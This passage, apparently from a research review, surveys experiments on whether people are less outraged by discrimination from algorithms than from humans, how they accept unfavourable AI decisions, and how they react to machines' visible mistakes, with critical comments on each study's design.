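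The study treats the first quality as mechanical objectivity, Daston and Galison's term, and calls the second empathic understanding. Both made the AI judge more acceptable, but empathy had the larger effect. It mattered especially to students who highly valued connections with other people.

Many of these students saw a machine's lack of emotion as a reason to keep it out of court. This is another way distrust can coexist with a belief in impartiality, since a person can tell a pollster that AI should not decide criminal cases precisely because they think it would apply the rules without feeling. But an empathic AI judge is hypothetical, and Swiss students, most of them in the humanities and social sciences, may not think like defendants.

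A consistent program can still discriminate, so students who approved of the consistent judge could not tell from its consistency whether it treated groups equally. The study did not measure whether they inferred that it did.

### From an answer to a complaint

People's survey answers may be a poor predictor of their behavior. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of those who used AI every day said they were worried about it, yet they kept using it. Someone who says that hiring software is probably biased may still accept a rejection without protest because they need to get on with the next application. A person who calls machines impartial may also become suspicious as soon as one turns them down. Even when people are asked to imagine a bad outcome, their responses can be unexpected. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) found in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that following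 an algorithm's advice did not reduce the blame people placed on a judge.

A pollster could better measure how beliefs about machines affect the reporting of errors by questioning people whom an employer or lender had recently refused. The pollster could ask whether they thought a program or a person had decided, whether they suspected bias, and what they did next. Many would be unable to answer the first question. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of people said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Applicants who do not know that a program made the decision cannot report a fault in it, whatever they believe about machines.

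## Experiments on reactions to discrimination and refusals by machines

Outside the laboratory, people often can't tell whether a program or a person turned them down. Researchers therefore use vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before answering questions. They write two versions that differ only in who makes the decision, an algorithm or a human, and assign each participant to one version at random. Any difference between the groups' average answers is due to the decision-maker or to chance.

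The best-known finding of this kind is that people are less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues named this the algorithmic outrage deficit and tested it in eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*.

### The same discrimination by a program and by a person

Their main vignette concerned AeonTech, a fictional software company that hired almost no women as engineers although many applied. Participants read that an external audit had traced this to the first stage of selection, where a rater gave each application one to five stars and only the best-rated applications reached the hiring committee. The rater, an HR specialist in one version and a self-learning program called SigmaEvalu8 in the other, had systematically given women fewer stars than men. The researchers modelled the story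 on a recruiting program that Amazon developed and then scrapped, which marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

In the first study, 240 Americans judged the rater on scales from 0 to 100. The objectivity scale measured how far they agreed that the rater was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. The program averaged 51 and the HR specialist 25. The prejudice scale used statements such as that the rater "dislikes women", and the program averaged 54 and the specialist 72. These scales come closer to measuring perceived neutrality than most poll questions do, because they cover motive and personal opinion. After reading that the program had marked women down, people thought it more objective than a person who had done the same, but no longer clearly objective, since 51 is the middle of the scale.

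Participants also judged whether the rater had discriminated, giving the program an average score of 80 and the human 89. The gap is small but odd, because one of the three statements they scored was that the rater "treated men and women differently", which they had all just read. Some people seem slightly reluctant to call a machine's unequal treatment discrimination, even when they know the facts.

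The second study measured outrage by asking participants how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discriminatory actions. The researchers asked about the actions because people might find it strange to be angry at a program. Average outrage was 61 for the program and 73 for the HR specialist, a standardised difference of d = 0.42 (the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random reader of the human version would be more outraged than a random reader of the algorithm version about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

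The first 240 participants in this study showed no statistically significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and stopped at 804. Pethig and Kroenung's study of job applicants had the same weakness, but the result from all 804 participants here was strong enough that it was unlikely to be due to chance, and further samples showed the same pattern.

| Sample | Type of discrimination | People recruited or reported | Outrage gap (d) |
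|---|---|---|---|
| US, main study | Gender | 804 | 0.42 |
| Replication A | Race | 122 | 0.80 |
| Replication B | Age | 241 | 0.34 |
| Replication C | Gender | 241 | 0.46 |
| Replication D, UK | Gender | 1,503 | 0.26 |
| Replication E | Race | 240 | 0.39 |
| Norwegian technology workers | Gender | 206 | 0.34 |

The UK sample was by far the largest and roughly matched the national population, so its figure of 0.26, the smallest in the table, is probably the best guide to the general public. With a gap of that size, if one randomly chosen person read about discrimination by a human and another read about discrimination by an algorithm, the first would be angrier about 57% of the time. British men were clearly less outraged when the discriminator was an algorithm, while the difference among women fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had not planned to compare men and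 women, but the result raises the possibility that people who share a victim's position make less allowance for an algorithm.

All these participants learned of the discrimination from the vignette. In the AeonTech story, an auditor had already noticed the skew and traced it to the rater. Those are the steps of the correction chain that applicants find hardest, since a real applicant would have seen only their own rejection. The experiments therefore test how people react to discrimination after they are told about it, and cannot show whether they would have noticed it themselves.

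Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, came closer to testing recognition by asking whether people see bias in a racial or gender disparity. People were less likely to see bias when an algorithm had produced the disparity, and less willing to act against it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, summarise the explanation as a belief that algorithms "blindly apply rules without considering who is being judged". This is a belief that algorithms don't favour anyone, whereas Bigman and colleagues stress the absence of a prejudiced motive. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's participants were shown the disparity, but a refused applicant would have to collect other people's results to find one.

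### Whether the missing motive explains the gap

Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged because they see less prejudice behind an algorithm's decision. Li and colleagues (2025), in seven studies with 1,757 participants, also point to the intentions people infer.

The main support for this argument is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. In the second AeonTech study, replacing the HR specialist with the program lowered perceived prejudice by about 15 points. Across participants, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 points more outrage. Multiplying the two gives 13 points, slightly more than the 12-point gap in outrage.

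But the researchers randomised only the decision-maker, not how prejudiced each participant thought it was, so the link between perceived prejudice and outrage is a correlation. Some participants may call the decision-maker sexist because they are already furious, and those who like to give extreme answers will score high on both scales. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that mediation gives limited support for a causal claim, and ran two further experiments to change the perceived motive directly.

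In one of these experiments, some participants read a few sentences about who had programmed the algorithm. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 5.85 when a man named Mr Davie had discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm of unstated origin had done so. When the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, outrage was 5.83, almost the same as for the man. It was only 4.96 when the algorithm came from a company founded by women that paid men and women equally. The researchers acknowledge that dislike of the sexist company might simply have affected every answer.

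The other experiment varied how human the algorithm seemed. Some participants read that it was "just like a human being" and formed its own tastes, and others read that it was a tool for calculation. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage was 52 in both groups. If perceived prejudice alone drove outrage, outrage should have risen too. The researchers suggest that people also forgive human-like machines more readily and that the two effects cancelled out. That may be right, but they had predicted that outrage would rise. The evidence is therefore stronger that people get angrier when they learn of prejudiced makers than when they attribute motives to the machine itself.

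This distinction matters for cases like iTutorGroup, where the EEOC alleged that people had programmed the age limits. A company that blames "the algorithm" in such a case draws attention away from people's role in the decision, which is what would most likely anger the public.

### Blame, liability and demands for repair

Feeling less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm isn't necessarily a mistake. Bigman and colleagues do not call it irrational, and they note that a biased algorithm may be easier to correct than a biased person. Someone who expects an engineer to fix the program within a week could be calm about the discrimination and still insist that the program be fixed.

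Their study of Norwegian technology workers gives this some support. The participants worked for five firms that supply banks and other financial companies, and 155 of them passed the attention check. They imagined that either a program or Mr Davie had penalised women's CVs at their own company. Outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 for the program and 6.60 for Mr Davie. The workers also said whether the company should apologise publicly, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women, and whether it should dismiss Mr Davie or discard the program. None of these answers differed significantly between the two versions. Among people this angry, a small drop in outrage may not reduce the demand for an investigation. However, with only 155 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

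Outrage at the company followed a different pattern from outrage at the discriminatory act. In another experiment, participants first learned only whether AeonTech screened applications with a program or an HR specialist, and they were already angrier at the company when it used a program (24 against 11 out of 100). After they learned of the discrimination, outrage rose to 65 with the program and 60 with the specialist, not a significant difference. The increase was smaller for the program, as the theory predicts. But a company worried about its reputation would care about the final level of outrage, which using an algorithm did not lower.

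When participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 versus 60). They also gave a company less credit for hiring many women if an algorithm was responsible. This fits the idea that people discount both good and bad results when they see no motive behind them.

The gap was wider on legal liability. In one study, 240 men read that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. They rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when the program had evaluated the candidates and 67 when the HR specialist had. If jurors reasoned the same way, victims of a biased program would find it harder to win, and companies would have less legal reason to fix the program.

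The questions nearly guaranteed some gap, though. Participants learned that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of intent, and one item stated that the company "acted out of intentional prejudice". A man who thought a program can't intend anything was applying the law as the researchers had described it. US employment law also allows claims without proof of intent over practices that affect groups unequally, but the study did not ask about those.

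### Accepting an unfavourable decision

Most participants in these experiments judged harm to someone else, but Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, asked people to imagine that the decision was about them. Across six experiments with 2,794 participants, people thought an AI was fairer than a human when the decision went against them.

In the first experiment, 177 students at an Asian university imagined being interns in a dispute with a colleague over credit for a project. Either an HR manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data decided the dispute. Participants then rated how fair, impartial and free of bias the decision-maker was. Among those who lost the dispute, and with it a job offer, the AI scored 0.72 points higher than the manager on a seven-point scale. Among those who won, the scores did not differ significantly. In a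 second experiment, 421 Americans stood to gain or lose a bonus, and the AI scored 0.53 points higher than the manager among those who lost.

These participants knew only the outcome and who had decided. Nobody had audited the system or accused it of discrimination. They were therefore in much the same position as a refused applicant, at the stage where most errors stop progressing toward correction.

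Two more experiments varied the severity of the outcome. Participants imagined that they had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift, and that an AI or a manager had decided on no penalty, a three-month suspension or dismissal. The AI's apparent fairness made the decision significantly more acceptable only when the outcome was dismissal. The result was the same among 248 Americans and 638 people elsewhere, most of them in Europe or Africa. If it holds outside the laboratory, a machine's apparent fairness makes people more willing to accept its decision when they have the most to gain from an appeal.

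"Acceptance" in these experiments means a rating from "very unacceptable" to "very acceptable". The statistical argument also has the same weakness as the outrage studies. The researchers randomised the decision-maker but not perceived fairness, so the link between perceived fairness and acceptance is a correlation.

One experiment measured behaviour by having 242 students at a university in Asia click on as many dots as they could in a fixed time. Each student believed that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. Whatever their score, every student was told that the round was unsatisfactory and that they must complete five more before the final one. Choi and Chao took final scores as a sign of how much effort people would make after a setback. They compared these scores among the 218 students who had followed the instructions, adjusting for initial performance.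 Students rated the AI as fairer than the assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round.

The students rated fairness after the final round, so a good score may have raised their ratings, rather than a sense of fairness improving their scores. They also had no way to contest the verdict, even though the researchers had fixed it in advance regardless of anyone's performance. With a button to request a review, the same experiment could have tested whether people challenge a machine less often than a person.

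### The lack of data on actual appeals

In a later article for managers, Chao and Choi write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision made by AI. Their experiments support the narrower claim that people rate such a decision as fairer and more acceptable. Someone who accepts a decision plausibly won't appeal it, but some people appeal decisions they think are fair, because they need the money or have nothing to lose, and others do nothing about decisions they think are outrageous.

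Lima and colleagues cite two studies of what people say they would do. In one, by Acikgoz and colleagues, people who thought a hiring algorithm was fairer were less likely to say they would sue. The other, by Marcinkowski and colleagues, linked lower perceived fairness to an intention to protest. Suing can take years, so people who say they would sue may not do it.

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, analysed real complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Of the complaints filed between 2018 and 2021, 621,219 include the customer's own account. They searched these for words such as "algorithm", "software" and "computer" and kept the 2,244 matching complaints that the bureau had marked as coming from older Americans. Of these, 264 also contained a word related to discrimination or unfairness,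 and these contained more negative language than the rest.

The dataset includes only people who complained, so it cannot show how many others stayed silent or whether they did so because they believed the machine was neutral. The word searches were also imprecise. The researchers counted any word containing "fair" as a sign of discrimination, which would include a customer's mention of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. To find stereotypes of older people, they searched for terms such as "vacation" and "grandchild", which customers might use only because the bank had blocked their card on a family holiday. The analysis shows how angry some complainants sounded, but it does not compare complaints about machines with complaints about people.

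The experiments therefore don't show whether people who dislike a decision go on to report it. Bigman and colleagues warn that the outrage deficit could let discrimination "go unnoticed and unopposed". They measured anger, blame and support for a verdict, which may all affect opposition but are not the same as filing a complaint.

### Unfair treatment by AI and later indifference

Being treated unfairly by a machine may also change how people respond to other people. In a series of experiments by Cian, Longoni and Kyung, either an AI or a human divided resources unfairly. Participants treated unfairly by the AI were later less likely than those treated unfairly by a human to punish a human wrongdoer in an unrelated interaction. The researchers call this AI-induced indifference, and they found it both before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

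These experiments suggest that people blame an AI less than they would blame a person for unfair treatment, and so feel less motivated to act against injustice afterwards. Unlike most of the work on outrage, the experiments concern what people do about wrongdoing. They give a reason to think that weaker blame for one decision could affect how people respond to other wrongdoing. For example, if scheduling software repeatedly gives a warehouse worker the worst shifts, the worker might become less willing to report a supervisor who knows about the fault and hides it.

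However, no such worker took part, and the experiments were about punishing people rather than reporting a fault in the AI. Both groups in the comparison that Cian and colleagues describe had been treated unfairly, so the machine may have made people indifferent, or unfair treatment by a human may have made them unusually eager to punish the next offender.

### When people condemn the machine

Other experiments have found strong hostility to discriminatory algorithms. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti ran four experiments with members of groups that US law protects from discrimination. The researchers expected participants to react most negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort them as a prejudiced human would, by treating them as typical members of a group.

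In the first experiment, 191 women read about a company whose recruiting algorithm was biased either against women or in their favour. Their attitudes to the company averaged 2.5 out of 7 when the algorithm was biased against women and 3.6 when it favoured them. Women who read about the bias against women were also more likely to think that the algorithm had relied on stereotypes, such as that women are emotional.

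The remaining experiments varied the explanation for the bias:

- **Car insurance.** Among 380 African Americans, attitudes to an insurer whose algorithm had discriminated against Black customers averaged 1.8 out of 7 when they learned that it had used a proxy, and 2.3 when they learned of no particular cause.
- **Facial recognition.** In a sample of 366 African Americans, willingness to recommend a hospital chain whose door-entry system had failed Black doctors averaged 3.2 when unrepresentative training data was to blame, and 4.0 when participants did not read this.
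- **Online courses.** A sample of 422 women judged a university that had disadvantaged women less harshly when its algorithm had used a statistical rule drawn from historical information. Attitudes averaged 4.7 with that explanation and 4.1 without it.

The result for online courses fits the idea that perceived neutrality protects a discriminatory system. Women in both groups read about harm to women, but minded it less when it seemed to follow from facts. Yet a statistical rule can be just as harmful as a proxy, and may be harder to remove because its owner can defend it as accurate.

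None of these experiments included a human decision-maker for comparison, so they don't contradict the outrage deficit. A Black driver may be furious at an insurer's algorithm but might have been even more furious at a racist sales agent. The experiments do show that machines can still provoke a great deal of outrage, and that people's reactions depend on how they think the machine reached its decision.

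*Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2024) compared White participants with people of colour in an experiment with 604 participants, and varied whether an algorithm discriminated against the participant or somebody else. People of colour thought the algorithm less fair and trusted it less when they were the target, while White participants showed the opposite pattern. Experience of discrimination may make people quicker to recognise it in a machine. If so, the bystanders in the AeonTech studies are a poor guide to how the people most often harmed would react. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the earlier suggestion that women who trust an algorithm over a male manager will be slow to suspect it, because their trust may not last after a bad decision.

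In two experiments with 1,193 participants, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) found that people across political leanings, races and genders condemned algorithms that favoured historically privileged groups in hiring and bail decisions. These experiments did not compare algorithms with human decision-makers either. But if people disapprove this broadly once they know an algorithm is biased, the belief that machines are neutral may do more damage before anyone exposes a bias than afterwards.

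A field experiment found that students reacted no differently to decisions attributed to an AI than to those attributed to a human. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied students at a German university who were choosing topics for presentations and projects in 39 real courses. The students entered their preferences in an online tool and were then told that either their lecturer or an AI had allocated the topics, though the procedure was the same in both cases. Among the 329 students in the final analysis, the researchers found evidence against any effect of this attribution on perceived fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage. Students who got a topic they wanted were happier with the process, whoever they thought had run it.

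Esch and colleagues found evidence against a difference, which is stronger than failing to detect one. They used a Bayesian method, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and collected data for four semesters until the evidence reached a threshold they had set in advance. Their students also received a decision that would apply to them, whereas most participants in this field only imagine one. However, the researchers assigned whole courses to the AI or the lecturer, so a few unusual courses could have influenced the result more than the number of students suggests.

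The stakes were also low, since a student given a third-choice presentation topic has lost little and has no particular reason to suspect prejudice. Choi and Chao found that even a three-month suspension was not severe enough to produce their effect, so a disappointing topic probably wouldn't produce it either. The field experiment is good evidence that people do not automatically treat a machine's decisions as fairer, but weak evidence of how they would react to losing a job or being refused a mortgage.

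### Reminders of bias and explanations of its source

If people accept refusals because they assume that machines are unbiased, an obvious remedy is to tell them that machines can be biased. Two studies of this remedy had conflicting results. In their last experiment, Choi and Chao reminded some participants that AI can reproduce human biases. According to Chao and Choi, those who read the reminder no longer believed that the AI was impartial, and they reacted to bad news in the same way whether it came from an AI or a human. The abstract of the original paper states more cautiously that such a reminder can "attenuate" the difference in reactions.

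Lima and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which 716 Americans read a vignette about a hiring algorithm that scored Black applicants below equally qualified White ones. Some participants received no explanation, some read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, and some also read that it would repeat any biases in those decisions. The explanations made participants more likely to believe that algorithms perpetuate bias, but average ratings of the hiring algorithm's fairness and of trust in it were much the same in all three groups.

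The results most likely differ because participants started with different information. Choi and Chao gave people an unfavourable decision with no evidence of discrimination, so the reminder raised a possibility they might not have considered. Lima and colleagues told everybody that an investigation had found racial bias. Their participants already thought the algorithm unfair, with average ratings around −1.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, so explaining where the bias came from could add little. Lima and colleagues note that ratings may have been too low to fall much further.

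Choi and Chao also measured the gap between an AI and a human, while Lima and colleagues measured only the algorithm's rating. An explanation could leave that rating unchanged in one setting and still close a gap in another. Jago and Laurin's findings, which Choi and Chao cite, are consistent with this reading. People who expected discrimination stopped preferring an algorithm after learning that it had been trained on human judgements, again before seeing any evidence against it.

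The content of a warning matters as well as its timing. In the experiment by Lima and colleagues, half of the participants also read about human employers' long history of discrimination against Black applicants. White participants who read this judged the algorithm more harshly, but participants from other racial groups judged it more favourably, even though it discriminated against Black people. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that a reminder of human prejudice makes a machine look better by comparison. People in the Exeter survey similarly judged AI more favourably after thinking about human recruiters. A warning that "this program learned its bias from prejudiced recruiters" mentions human prejudice as well as the program's bias, so it may lead the people it is meant to protect to view the program more favourably.

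General knowledge of AI does not seem to replace a specific warning. Among the Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew most about AI showed the largest outrage deficit, and those who said they knew least showed none, although the study relied on these self-assessments. Knowing how a program works may make it easier to see its bias as a technical fault.

A reminder can also make people suspicious of fair refusals. In the earlier worked example, an applicant's suspicion after one refusal depended mostly on how suspicious they had been beforehand. A reminder that raised this initial suspicion from 5% to 30% would greatly increase the number who thought of complaining, even among people refused by a perfectly fair program, because it contains no information about their own case. An employer could test whether the extra complaints are worth having by sending the reminder with a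 random half of its refusals, offering everyone refused a review, and counting how many reviews in each half find a mistake.

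## Experiments on reactions to a machine's obvious mistakes

People who read about discrimination tend to be less angry when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is. Yet people who watch a machine make mistakes often lose confidence in it faster than in a person who makes worse ones. Both findings may arise because high expectations of machines lead people to notice isolated errors, such as an absurd answer, too readily and systematic ones, such as a skew against women, not readily enough. Some experiments fit this explanation, but the most direct test suggests the opposite.

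### The first demonstrations of algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the best-known evidence that people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. A 2026 review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, still cites it for the claim that people discount algorithmic advice after a few errors.

In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results. Others made their own predictions and saw how far off they were, a third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone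 then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it forecast better than humans did. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions studies, and nearly twice the model's error in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

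In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get about 17 right themselves. The model got six right, and human forecasters got about two. Seeing the results halved both estimates, to 15 and 8. But confidence in the model's forecasts fell significantly, while people's confidence in their own did not. Disappointment that the model wasn't perfect cannot fully explain why people turned away from it, because seeing it err also put off those who still thought it more likely than themselves to be exactly right.

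In these studies, researchers measured participants' confidence in the model's accuracy and their willingness to bet on it, but did not ask whether participants thought the model had motives or favourites. The mistakes were obvious only because participants were shown the true result after each forecast, which a real admissions officer never sees for a rejected student. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see.

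Abandoning a machine is also different from reporting its faults. The participants could only switch to a human forecaster, and in real use someone who switches may not tell anyone why. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A recruiter who can raise a wrongly low score may therefore keep using the software and correct one case at a time without telling the developer that anything is wrong.

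### When people prefer the machine

Other researchers found that people preferred a machine's advice. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain the conflict with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Their main result is a pair of averages rather than a single overall effect:

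- People preferred AI (d = 0.27) where they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment.
- People preferred humans (d = 0.50) where either condition was missing.

The first gap is about as large as the outrage gap in Bigman and colleagues' UK sample. MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) contrasts stock forecasts, for which people readily turn to AI, with skin cancer, for which patients often prefer a doctor even when an AI is more accurate. These patients may still believe that the machine is impartial, as may the consumers who feared that automated healthcare would overlook what was unique about them.

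The two averages are only a rough guide to any particular case. MIT Sloan explains that coders rated each context for the AI's perceived capability and the need for personal treatment, as the original participants did not all say how capable they thought the AI was. Results also varied widely within each category. For tasks that favour AI, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a likely range for a new study from a slight preference for humans (d = −0.14) to a clear preference for AI (d = 0.67). The articles it lists date from 2022 or earlier, so they mostly predate the public's experience with chatbots. The online repository for a newer meta-analysis, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, reports that resistance to AI shrinks as studies become more realistic.

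Qin and colleagues pooled many kinds of preferences, from participants who had seen a machine err and from those who hadn't, so their averages can't show whether people react more harshly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's.

### Identical loan predictions from an analyst and a model

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) compared reactions to identical mistakes attributed to a human or a machine. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, five men and five women, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. Some participants believed a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others believed a statistical model had. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had actually repaid.

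Four of the ten predictions were wrong, and each wrong one marked a reliable borrower as a bad risk. In the unbiased version, the misjudged borrowers were two men and two women. In the biased version, all four were women.

After seeing a mistake, participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (d = 0.33) and were less willing to see their own bank use it (d = 0.53). Before the first error, their ratings of the two did not differ significantly, so these participants did not start out thinking the model was fairer.

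After the first error in the biased version, where mistakes were skewed against women, the model's fairness rating dropped further than the analyst's (d = 0.43). In the unbiased version, where mistakes were scattered, the drops did not differ significantly. This is the opposite of what the proposed reconciliation implies, which is that the skew should have hurt the model less than scattered mistakes did. Mok and colleagues suggest that people may expect human mistakes to be biased and hold machines to a higher standard. On that view, a reputation for neutrality makes visible bias more damaging to a machine, much as a reputation for accuracy makes an obvious mistake more surprising.

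This result is weaker than it looks because each of the four groups had only about 45 people, and the model also tended to lose more than the analyst in the unbiased version, by 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the question. Finding a significant gap in one version but not the other does not show that the two gaps differ.

The drop may also partly be a reaction to a single mistake that harmed a woman. With four errors shuffled among ten cases, the first comes at about the second case on average. At that point, a participant in the biased version had seen one woman wrongly marked down and perhaps one correct prediction, which is hardly enough to reveal a pattern.

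Participants' comments at the end are better evidence that some people noticed the skew. The researchers could classify 34 comments about the model, eight of which mentioned unfairness, and 44 about the analyst, four of which did. Two people who had seen the biased analyst called the analyst fair. These numbers are very small, but nobody had told the participants to look for bias, and if anything they noticed it more readily in a machine.

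### Inconsistency and lack of control

Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, proposed that people have two opposing reactions when a machine fails. They resent the failure because they expect machines to perform consistently, but they also excuse it because they think machines have less control over events.

In the first experiment, 541 US adults read that a patient had died after brain surgery or that they themselves had lost a lawsuit over stolen savings. The surgeon or jury was either human or an AI robot. Fairness ratings averaged 2.28 out of 5 for the AI and 2.72 for the humans. Participants thought the AI had performed less consistently, which was associated with a 0.10-point decrease in fairness ratings. They also thought it had less control over the outcome, which was associated with a 0.03-point increase. Both perceptions were in the predicted direction,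 but together they account for only 0.07 of the 0.44-point gap.

The participants could not see whether anyone had made a mistake, since patients can die after competent surgery and juries can rightly reject a claim. The experiment therefore measured reactions to bad outcomes. Participants also had to judge consistency from a single event. The results conflict with Choi and Chao's finding that people think an AI fairer than a human when a decision goes against them. This may be because Choi and Chao's stories matched the manager's experience with the AI's, whereas Jones-Jang and Park described their surgeon as having a Harvard medical degree and told readers little about the robot's expertise, a limitation they acknowledge.

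In a second experiment, 599 people imagined losing a lawsuit or being turned down for a job after an interview, when experts had given them either a 97% or a 50% chance of success. Participants rated the AI and the human about equally fair when the chance was 50%, but rated the AI as less fair when it was 97%. Jones-Jang and Park take this as a sign that people expect perfection from machines, but the 97% was the participant's chance of success, not the machine's accuracy. The result may be more useful for understanding who complains, since people who expect to succeed have more reason to be suspicious when they don't.

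People can punish a machine for a mistake only if they attribute the mistake to it, and they may blame a human expert instead. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants dealt with a technician supported by AI. When the technician performed badly, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two changes differed. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) found signs of the same pattern with academic advisers, although the researchers used trust ratings to infer whom participants held responsible. Both experiments varied the expert's performance, so participants may have been right not to blame the AI. A client who sees only a bad result often can't tell whether the expert or the AI caused it.

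### From one failure to other systems

A machine's failure can also damage the reputation of machines that had no part in it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had calculated her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

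Longoni and colleagues argue that people think algorithms resemble one another more than humans do. When the researchers told participants that states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had little in common, the gap disappeared. This is evidence against explaining the gap by a general dislike of algorithms, which should have persisted despite the message.

The gap also disappeared when participants learned that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. The expected likelihood of error fell from 5.39 to 4.30, slightly below the figure for a person working alone. Participants had no information about whether that person would catch the algorithm's mistakes, so the mere presence of a human reassured them.

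In one study directly relevant to feedback channels, 200 participants read that either an algorithm or a person at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had mishandled most consumer complaints. They then said whether they would take a complaint to their own state's consumer agency if it used an algorithm, or a person, to handle claims. On a scale where 7 meant they definitely would not, the averages were 4.36 for the algorithm and 3.56 for the person. In this study, distrust of machines, rather than faith in their neutrality, made people less willing to complain. But every participant read about a failure, so some of the reluctance may have existed beforehand.

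### Whether the type of error explains the difference

If people pay too much attention to isolated errors and too little to systematic ones, the results should split by type of error, but they do so only partly.

| Experiments | What went wrong | How participants learned of it | Whom they judged more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Inaccurate forecasts | True result after each forecast | The machine |
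| Mok and colleagues, unbiased version | Wrong predictions about men and women | True result after each case | No significant difference in the drop after the first error |
| Mok and colleagues, biased version | Wrong predictions about women only | True result after each case | The machine |
| Longoni and colleagues | Wrong benefit calculations, usually many | News story or official review | Other machines |
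| Bonezzi and Ostinelli | Unequal results for two groups | Description of the disparity | The person |
| Bigman and colleagues | Lower scores for women | Audit described in the story | The person |

The forecasting experiments and the studies of described discrimination fit the proposal. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's result fits it best, because it concerns recognising bias and not only reacting to it. The biased loan predictions do not fit, and neither does research on self-driving cars cited by Longoni and colleagues. In that research, people thought harm to a pedestrian was more permissible when an automated vehicle caused it, even though such a collision is a single, highly visible event.

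The results seem to depend more on what researchers ask than on the type of error. Longoni and colleagues divide earlier work into studies of reliance, which found that people abandon a failing algorithm sooner than a failing human, and studies of moral judgement, which found that people blame the algorithm less. Someone can consider a program useless without being angry at it. Ratings of fairness combine both kinds of judgement, which may be why they favour the machine in Choi and Chao's experiments and the human in Mok and colleagues'. If this is right, people would often stop using a machine that makes mistakes, where they can, but would not be angry enough to complain.

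Of these researchers, only Mok and colleagues varied both the type of error and the decision-maker. But they told participants after every case whether the person had repaid, which removed the main obstacle to noticing a skew. Their design could test the claim about noticing if participants learned who had repaid only at the end and could flag predictions or a suspected pattern along the way.

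## Experiments with doctors, recruiters and loan officers given wrong advice

Unlike the participants in Mok and colleagues' loan experiment, doctors and recruiters seldom learn the right answer after each case, so they have to spot a machine's error from the case itself. Researchers test how often they do this by giving them wrong advice on cases with known answers and counting their mistakes.

Wrong advice usually makes professionals less accurate, but this can happen for many reasons. They may think the machine is more accurate than they are, be short of time, fear blame for ignoring it, or have had no firm opinion to begin with. They may also believe that the machine has no motive or favourites, but these experiments were seldom designed to separate the effect of that belief from the other causes.

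### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

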